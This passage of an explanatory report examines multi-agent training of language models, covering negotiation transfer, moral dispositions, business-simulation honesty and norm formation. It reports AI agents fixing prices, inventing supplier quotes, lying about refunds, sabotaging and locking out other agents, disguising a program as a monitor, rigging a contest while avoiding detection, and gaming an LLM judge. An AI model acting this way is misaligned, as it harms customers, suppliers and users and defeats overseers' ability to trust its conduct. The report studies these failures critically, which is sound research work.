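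The average score was 0.43. It approached 0.9 in one scenario but was low in most, and only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Some agents lost track of their goals or behaved selfishly, and some acted in ways their designers' code was not meant to produce.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Scores were about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in settings labelled as requiring persuasion, following conventions, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The last of these was the contest's closest equivalent to norm enforcement. Smith and colleagues conclude that agents struggled most with persuasion and norm enforcement, and had moderate success in negotiation. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because scores were also lower in settings labelled as requiring negotiation. The labels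 also overlap heavily, since every setting except haggling required persuasion, including both settings that required agents to discourage antisocial behaviour. An agent that failed to keep a strike together may therefore have lacked either skill.

A separate analysis by Smith and colleagues, which estimated each entry's abilities from its pattern of scores, gives the conclusion some support. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best entries apart from the baseline, while the worst entries were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

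Several teams reported much better scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, a sign that they had overfitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Changing the co-players could also change the ranking. In a final round, the leading entries and the baseline agent played with each other. The entry that had the highest Elo rating in the 14 new scenarios had the lowest of the six agents in this round, below the baseline, although other ways of counting the results put it fourth.

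## Do social skills learned in one environment carry over to other tasks?

Transfer means that a behaviour learned in one environment appears in another without further training. An agent that can haggle with any stranger over a bicycle may still be bad at negotiating a salary. Near transfer is improvement at a similar task, such as a different negotiation. Far transfer is improvement at a task that looks very different from the training, such as a mathematics test. In dispositional transfer, the agent keeps following a principle, such as never cheating a partner who has cooperated, where nobody rewards it for doing so.

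A model trained in one environment can score better on a new task without any social skill having carried over. Training in almost any game teaches a model to give its answers in the required format, and may teach it to reason at greater length. Both can raise scores on many kinds of tests. If a language model does the scoring, the trained model may also have learned to write text that the scorer rates highly.

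### From one negotiation to another

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, measured near transfer among six environments, using a training system they call SocialRL:

- In Deal or No Deal, two players divide Lewis and colleagues' books, hats and balls.
- In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood.
- In Craigslist, a buyer and a seller haggle over an advertised item.
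- In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms, including salary and workplace.
- In Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting with someone who prefers different times.
- In Marketplace, a buyer again haggles over a price, but with different software and different sellers.

The agent received one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation. In the price games, the reward was the agent's share of the surplus, as in Bergemann and colleagues' environment. In Craigslist, however, the range to be divided ran from the buyer's target to the advertised price. In Calendar, the reward depended on how the chosen time compared with the best and worst times when both sides were free. In the remaining three games, the reward rose most steeply around a deal that was both fair and efficient.

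Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in each of six games, producing six specialists. With rewards multiplied by 100, the untrained model averaged 38.9. The specialists averaged 61.9 in the games they had trained in, level with GPT-5.1 and below GPT-5.5 (70.8). Every specialist then played all six games. The table shows how many points each kind of training added or removed in each game. Bold marks the game the specialist trained in.

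| Trained in | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained score* | *58* | *48* | *32* | *48* | *30* | *17* |
| Deal or No Deal | **+7** | +2 | −4 | 0 | +7 | −2 |
| CaSiNo | +1 | **+3** | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Craigslist | −2 | +2 | **+27** | −3 | −4 | +32 |
| Job Interview | +3 | +4 | +1 | **+12** | +7 | −1 |
| Calendar | +2 | 0 | −15 | −17 | **+24** | 0 |
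| Marketplace | −3 | −1 | +18 | −11 | −3 | **+66** |

Training in either of the two price games greatly raised scores in the other. Excluding those two effects, training in one game lowered the score in another by an average of 1.3 points. Job Interview was the only game where training raised scores more than slightly across the other games, perhaps because its five terms give an agent practice at trading one term for another.

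A single tactic, opening with a low offer, may be all that carried over between the price games. The untrained Marketplace buyer opened at 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and it revealed its budget in 62% of its opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never mentioned its limit. The Craigslist buyer also learned to open below its own target, doing so in 78% of games, up from 3%. These habits help in any negotiation over a price. They are less useful for working out which terms of a job offer matter to the other side, and Marketplace training lowered the model's score on that task by 11 points.

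Most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace also came from imitation. Hua and colleagues had the model imitate example negotiations before reinforcement learning in the price games, because it rarely tried a low opening offer on its own. A version that had only imitated Craigslist negotiations scored 44 in Marketplace, compared with 49 for the full specialist. Imitation also raised the share of the Craigslist buyer's messages that mentioned market prices from 4% to 30%. The game provided no information about such prices, so the buyer was making some of them up.

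Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo have almost the same structure, but training on one barely affected performance on the other. There was little to gain, however, since even the CaSiNo specialist improved by only 3 points in its own game. Many of the small numbers in the table are no larger than the variation between repeated tests. Those tests reused the same trained models, so they don't show how much the pattern would change with retraining.

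### Merging the specialists

Hua and colleagues also trained a single model on all six games, one after another, and used the table to choose the order. Calendar came first because training on it lowered performance on Craigslist and Job Interview. Craigslist and Marketplace were placed back to back, and Job Interview came last because training on other games tended to lower performance on it. The resulting model averaged 62.7, slightly above the average for the six specialist models. A random order gave about 58, and an order designed to be bad gave 56.

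The biggest surprise was Calendar, where the final model scored 74 and the specialist 54. In tests during training, the final model's Calendar score rose from 62 to 76 while it practised the two games about dividing items. This fits the table, in which both games helped with Calendar. But Hua and colleagues chose which version of the model to keep at each stage partly by its Calendar score, and they report only one training run for each order.

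Their other method, which needed less compute, used the specialists as teachers. A new model played the games and was trained to give each word a probability closer to the one the relevant specialist would have given. After 60 steps it averaged 59.7. One small model can therefore hold most of the skills, even though learning one can damage another.

### Predicting the other side's next move

Hua and colleagues also tested whether explicit training in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and believe, helps a model. On each turn, the model wrote down its estimate of what the other side valued, then chose a move and predicted the reaction.

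Telling the untrained model to make these guesses and predictions lowered its average score in four of the games from 45 to 35. Training worked better. GPT-5.2 wrote example negotiations that included the guesses and predictions, and a model trained to imitate them averaged 55, compared with 50 for a model trained to imitate ordinary negotiations. When one model learned all four games at once, the averages were 53 with the guesses and predictions and 50 without them.

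The untrained model was fairly good at guessing the other side's preferences, with 62% accuracy, but it predicted their next move correctly only 54% of the time. Training raised its accuracy at predicting moves by about 30 percentage points. Across the trained models, those that predicted moves better also negotiated better, while the accuracy of their guesses about preferences made little difference. This is plausible because knowing that someone wants the hats doesn't tell an agent whether they will walk away from a particular offer. But the training examples with predictions also contained more reasoning. A control group that imitated equally long reasoning about something else would show whether the predictions themselves helped.

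### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPIRAL* that skills learned in much simpler games carried over to very different tasks. They trained language models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which uses three cards and a single round of betting) and a negotiation over resources in which one side wins and the other loses. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science.

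A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. Some roles are easier than others, so each role in each game had its own baseline, a running average of past results, which was subtracted from the score. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first and +1.4 for the second. Without these separate baselines, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

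The table shows average scores on the eight tests. For comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues had each model imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
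| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play also worked better than training against fixed opponents. One model trained against a fixed Gemini model until it won 62.5% of their games, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than a model that trained against itself.

Little of this transfer seems to depend on social skill. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score to 43.4, nearly the full gain, although the game's players never talk to each other. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits of reasoning, such as working through a problem case by case. They used GPT-4.1 to label the models' reasoning, and it found this habit in 72% of games late in training and 71% of mathematics solutions. But working through cases is a standard way to solve mathematics problems, so the models may not have learned it from the games.

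### Did the games matter?

The gains were large for the three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and small for the two models that had. This difference is consistent with the games mainly teaching the models to answer properly. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 24.5% for random moves, probably because it was failing to make legal moves. Across six games, three of them not used in training, the trained model won 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% for an instruction-tuned model with no training in the games.

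Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, ran the best test of these explanations. They had Qwen3-32B produce several kinds of training examples, and smaller models imitated the same amount of text from each. One kind came from Liu, Yu and colleagues' three games, and another from a set of 29 families of games, 26 of them written by a language model. A third kind consisted of logic, tracking and mathematics problems that had nothing to do with games. The last kept the games and the answer format but left out the reasoning. These are average scores on 13 tests:

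| Training examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Games without reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Three original games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Problems unrelated to games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| 29 families of games | 62.5 | 47.9 |

Learning the format was clearly not enough, although leaving out the reasoning is a harsh control because it also teaches a model to answer without thinking. Ordinary problems worked as well as the three original games for Qwen and far better for Mistral-Nemo, which the original games didn't help at all. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, whatever the subject. After this imitation, self-play on the three original games added only 0.2 to 1.9 points in the four models Li and colleagues tested.

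The larger set of games produced larger gains than the original three on every model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the extra gain was mostly in mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic to score a hand, so the model was practising mathematics as it played.

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran Liu, Yu and colleagues' code on the smaller Qwen model. After training, the score on one mathematics test rose from about 24% to 42%, as in the original study. On another, AMC-23, it fell from 50% to 45%, whereas the original study found a rise from 42% to 62%. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop is two questions, and the original figures are less affected by chance because they average 32 attempts at each question.

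Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins can't separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was, and scaled the reward by that rating. The resulting model scored 60% on AMC-23, a mathematics test with fixed answers, so GPT-4's ratings can't have inflated the score directly. But the ratings also rewarded the model for reasoning in terms of cases and expected values, so the improvement is weaker evidence that playing games teaches such reasoning.

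*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It compares language models before and after reinforcement learning, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. The features that training strengthened were tied to the prompt rather than to general reasoning.

### Scoring single messages in a conversation

In Sotopia, an environment for social role-play, two agents, each with a private goal, act out scenes such as comforting a friend or settling an argument between flatmates. Unlike mathematics problems, these scenes have no answer key, so a language model rates how well each agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10.

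*Sotopia-RL* (2025) introduced rewards for individual messages because a single rating at the end, like a reward for winning Among Us, gives little information about which messages helped. A language model reads the finished conversation and judges how much each message contributed to the outcome, and the agent is trained on these judgements. The reward also covers things besides the goal, such as the relationship between the characters, so an agent gains less if it harms these to get its way. The trained agent scored 8.31 on the full set of scenes and 7.17 on a harder subset, significantly better than earlier methods. Both the message-level scores and the broader reward were necessary for this result.

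In the Sotopia tests, language models supply both the reward and the final score, so the agent could do well by learning what such judges score highly. For instance, it might announce that the two characters have reached an understanding when they have only stopped arguing. Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to exploit its judge much more crudely, by adding text that appeared to come from the judge. Rewarding several criteria at once makes this harder, but the judge may make similar mistakes on all of them. Hua and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because a program computed each reward from the final deal. The Sotopia tests also took place in the agent's training environment, so they are evidence of skill in role-play and not of transfer to other kinds of conversation.

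### Carrying a principle into another game

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) rewarded a language model for following a moral principle in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, to test whether the learned disposition carried over to other tasks. One reward, based on duty, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The other, based on concern for welfare, was the sum of both players' payoffs.

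Both rewards produced more cooperative play. A model that had first learned to defect by training on its own payoffs gave up this strategy when switched to a moral reward. The change may not be permanent, since Piche and colleagues' models lost their cooperative habits just as readily when the reward favoured greed.

Tennant and colleagues then had the models play four other games with two moves each. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games. But the welfare-trained model had learned to cooperate rather than to maximize the players' combined score, and it kept cooperating even where defecting would have produced a higher total.

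The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma make this mistake easy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A model can therefore earn the highest reward by always cooperating, without adding up the payoffs. The duty has the same weakness, because a model that never defects can't break it. Training on several games, including some where the principle requires defecting, would rule out this shortcut, much as training in varied kitchens kept Jha and colleagues' agents from memorising a route.

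Swapping the meanings of the two move labels also changed the models' behavior. They had apparently tied part of what they learned to a particular word, and that part would be useless in a game that used other words.

Later work has tried other ways to teach a principle. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to imitate the choices that a selfish or a moral player would make in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. The moral player gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. If a simpler rule would produce the same moves, it is unclear whether the model has learned the principle or the simpler rule, as with Tennant and colleagues' rewards.

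*MoralReason* (2025) reports on models trained to reason about moral dilemmas according to a particular ethical theory. On dilemmas unlike those in training, the models shifted towards utilitarian or duty-based decisions, depending on which theory they were rewarded for following. Training in virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, had little effect, apparently because the original model already tended to decide that way. This is better evidence that a principle can carry over to new cases, but a model gives up nothing by choosing an answer to a written dilemma, whereas it can lose points by cooperating in a game.

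Even current models don't always apply moral principles consistently. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study in which reordering the same considerations changed up to 22% of a frontier model's moral judgements, though at least one of the four models tested never changed its judgement. A principle that does carry over can also leave a model open to exploitation by selfish agents, as *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes.

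## Does training for competition make models less honest?

A model that gets better at winning may also become less honest. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyer learned to cite market prices it knew nothing about, and most of the models in *Moloch's Bargain* became more misleading as they learned to please an audience. Those were research experiments on small models, but in May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a similar problem in a model it had already released.

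Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained partly on business skills and on resisting agents that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model no longer misbehaved in the same ways in a simulated business, but it made less money, was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without this side effect.

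The short passage doesn't describe the training or explain how Anthropic traced the dishonesty to it. If the reward depends on profit and nothing checks a model's claims, training can teach it to lie. For example, if a model gets 20 cents a can off by falsely telling a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, training makes such claims more likely. Liu and colleagues' buyer, which said it could go no higher when it had $26 to spare, probably learned to bluff this way. Practice against cheats might also teach a model to treat everyone it deals with as an opponent. Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 can't show which of them caused the dishonesty.

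### A year running a vending machine

The simulated business was Vending-Bench 2, built by Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco that tests AI models. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers and negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices, and cope with late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Some suppliers are dishonest. The model is scored only on how much money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the results, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

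In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. The models know that their competitors are AI agents, but they don't know which model is which because each uses a human pseudonym. The models can also use a tool to report unfair behaviour.

A model in the Arena can mistreat suppliers, customers or competitors, and it can mistreat one group without mistreating the others. Cooperation between agents is not necessarily good for anyone else. Sellers who fix prices, for example, cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. If one seller breaks the agreement, it goes back on its word, but its customers pay less.

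### What successive models did

These are the final balances when each model ran a machine alone. "Max" and "High" are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 (Max), $7,971 (High) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (Max), $5,787 (High) |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

Futurism reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had beaten Gemini 3 Pro's balance of just under $5,500. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable Claude model, all used deceptive tactics. They formed price cartels, invented competing quotes to get better prices from suppliers, and lied to customers about paying refunds. They also used their control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

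Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instances of the earlier deception or power-seeking, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, less often than its predecessors. In one case it agreed to coordinate with competitors, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

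Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it spent over $9,000 on a "membership" that a supplier talked it into. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. Some of that advantage may have come from the invented quotes, and an honest model would have to give up that part, but nobody has measured how large it is.

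Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the old behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never accepted them.

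In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordinating prices was also more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

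Opus 5 then set the record for a model running a machine alone, averaging $11,182. TechFeed reports that it came second in an Arena contest in July 2026 with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (about $3,200). Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

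The number of broken agreements is hard to interpret without knowing how many each model made, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Still, the overall results contrast with Anthropic's own testing. The company had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a model may be honest with the person it works for but dishonest with suppliers in a simulated market.

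### Training, instructions or capability?

All these models have the same goal of making as much money as possible, which probably encourages them to cheat but can't explain why some cheat more than others. Cheating also isn't necessary, since GPT-5.5 refused every offer to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. It had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 with what Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) calls clean tactics, although the article relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. The record balance is less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could make, so models seem to have plenty of room to improve honestly.

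General capability doesn't explain the difference well either. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests but was more honest in the simulation. Mythos Preview was more capable than both and behaved like Opus 4.7. A model may need to be capable to run a cartel for months, but its capability doesn't determine whether it tries to.

That leaves training as the most plausible cause of the differences, though not necessarily the particular training that Anthropic removed. Removing it would help explain why Opus 4.8 improved. But Opus 4.6 had already lied and formed cartels, so either it had received similar training or something else also produces this behaviour. Fable 5 may have returned to the behaviour because of a new attempt to teach business skills, or because of ordinary training on tasks where only the result counts.

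Comparing two releases also can't isolate the effect of business training, because Anthropic presumably changed many other things between them, any of which could have affected how the models treat suppliers. Opus 4.8 became more honest even in areas that have little to do with business. For example, it was much less likely than any earlier model to keep quiet about flaws in code. A controlled experiment would train two copies of the same model, one with the business training and one without, and compare them both inside and outside simulated markets. El and Zou came closer by testing the same models before and after training, but their models were far smaller.

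Anthropic's explanation still deserves some weight, because the company monitors how individual training environments affect its models' behaviour and so has evidence that outsiders lack. It also had little to gain by admitting that it had made a commercial product less honest, and it accepted a worse result on a public benchmark to fix the problem.

### How much did honesty cost?

Opus 4.8 ended the year with 73% less money than Opus 4.7 at the Max setting, but only 27% less at the High setting. At Max, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, which filled up its memory, so it had to replace its history with summaries more than twice as often. Andon Labs thinks the gap was probably larger at Max because Opus 4.8 forgot more.

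Other mistakes had no obvious connection to honesty. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. In the Arena, it charged much more for Coke than its competitors and refused to lower the price when sales stopped. The fall in earnings at Max therefore greatly overstates how much removing the training hurt performance. The losses to scams and the weaker negotiating are better evidence that removing it did some harm, because the training was meant to teach these skills.

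Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. This may be another consequence, since practice against manipulative agents should make a model better at ignoring them. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice.

It is also unclear whether the improvement would hold where nobody is checking, because Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down chances to cheat mainly to avoid the consequences. It rejected one price-fixing proposal as "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times considered what punishments the simulation might contain. Older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

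Bad behaviour in Vending-Bench is also harder to interpret because models often realise it's a simulation, and may lie in it much as people bluff in poker. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement it could pass off as "market stabilization".

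But treating everything as a game would not explain why Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, and warns against reading too much into a single test.

### Can a model be wary without being dishonest?

Spotting lies and telling them are different skills, so it should be possible to train a model to spot lies without training it to lie. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether a Claude agent could spot lies. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that this might happen. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions.

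Newer models did better. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. But dealing with a fraudulent wholesaler is harder than this test, because a buyer may have no second source to check the wholesaler's claims against.

Making a model generally more suspicious would create a different problem, because agents sometimes need to believe each other. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. To succeed, they had to speak up against the apparent consensus and believe each other when they did. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared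 with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues solved a small version of this problem by training models on an equal mix of cases where they should hold firm and cases where they should give way. Training against scams could likewise include both honest and dishonest suppliers. The reward would also have to penalize lying, since profit alone doesn't.

### Matching prices without talking

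Anthropic's pricing experiments suggest that agents can collude without any chance to learn how from their market. Three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, which they all bought at the same wholesale price. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit.

Economists call this set-up Bertrand competition. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and everyone charges 15. A seller who drops to 14.90 attracts nearly all the customers, so the others have to cut their prices too, and this continues until the price is close to 10. But if the sellers compete repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep prices high, as it sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

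When the agents could talk privately, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication and left only a public board listing everyone's prices, the agents still matched each other to the penny.

The private messages are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in a fiercely competitive market also end up charging the same price, one close to cost. Anthropic calls the matching collusion but does not report how far the matched prices were above wholesale, which would distinguish collusion from competition.

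The agents were also all Claude models, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their copy of a project. Agents this similar might arrive at the same price without any agreement between them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, though, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

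If the agents did keep prices high without messaging each other, banning private messages would not protect customers. Training the agents to be more honest might not help, because they would not have to lie or break a promise.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Deception can also arise when nobody has told the agents to compete. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

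All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and in some cases locked the others out of the system. Some disguised what they were doing, including Opus 4.8, which made one of its programs look like a harmless system monitor. So removing the business training had not made it honest in every kind of conflict.

The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut out the others or the conflict did not end. According to Anthropic, these two models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In the successful runs, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. Many then apologised, removed their harmful programs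 and asked a person to decide.

The 98% figure is based only on how the runs ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent first won by force and later reversed its actions. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not automatically better at cooperating, since they can also take forceful action faster. In a real company, a lockout could do serious damage before any truce.

A truce between agents can also be bad for their users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks.

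## Do groups of agents form norms, and do the norms last?

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, Claude agents acting as sellers charged identical prices even though they could not message each other. The shared price may be only a convention, or it may be a norm, meaning that sellers would disapprove of or retaliate against one that charged less. If sellers would keep to the price even when nobody could retaliate, they have internalised the norm.

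Copying alone can produce a pattern that looks like a norm. Female fruit flies that see others mate with males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference spreads through the population. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* uses this example to ask whether conformity is enough for a norm or whether the group must also enforce it. To tell whether agents have internalised a norm, *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests looking at how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. Researchers could test this by removing the punishment and seeing whether agents still comply.

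### Agreeing on a name

Language models form conventions easily. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent in the pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its prompt did not mention the group.

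With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter after about 15 rounds, or about 30 plays per agent. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Agreement is self-reinforcing because agents tend to keep a letter that has just worked and drop one that has just failed. In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time.

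The group's choice was not entirely random. In the two-letter version, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose Q and M about equally often, but its later choices favoured M. If it had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this pushed most groups towards M, and asking a single agent for its first choice would not have revealed them.

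Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied how this bias depends on group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate thousands of agents with little compute. A single Llama agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. This size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the word pair.

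Once a group had settled on a letter, it normally kept using it. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firm these norms were by adding agents that always played the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest, and the share needed was higher when the group had settled on the letter its model favoured. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure.

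These are only conventions. Agents could not punish anyone, and a mismatch penalized both players equally, regardless of who had departed from the usual letter. Following the group was also in each agent's own interest, so the experiment can't show whether a group would keep a rule that some members could gain by breaking.

### A thousand agents following the majority

Agents may come to agree even when they gain nothing by it. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), each agent started with one of two meaningless options. Then, one at a time, agents saw a list of everyone's current choices and chose again. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

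For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed the formula

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

Here m is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first option, so m is 0.2. With β at 1, an agent picks that option about 60% of the time, so the majority stays roughly the same size. With β at 3.75, the agent picks it 82% of the time and the majority grows quickly.

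Larger groups need a higher β for everyone to agree, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, which limits the size of group that can reach agreement. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

The more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so current models may well be able to agree in groups of more than 1,000. But the agents only had to copy the more popular answer, much as the fruit flies did. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks. He also warned that individually well-behaved agents can settle into bad collective behaviour through conformity alone.

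### Why a pointless rule can help

Punishing those who break a norm usually requires the punisher to give something up. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied how agents learn to punish norm violations. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the many kinds was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry was worth just 1 point. Because of this long delay, agents that had no rule to guide them never learned to avoid the poison.

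In a second version, the other agents saw an agent change colour after it ate a poisonous berry. Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had changed colour, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A selfish agent therefore had a reason to punish rule-breakers and leave the rest alone.

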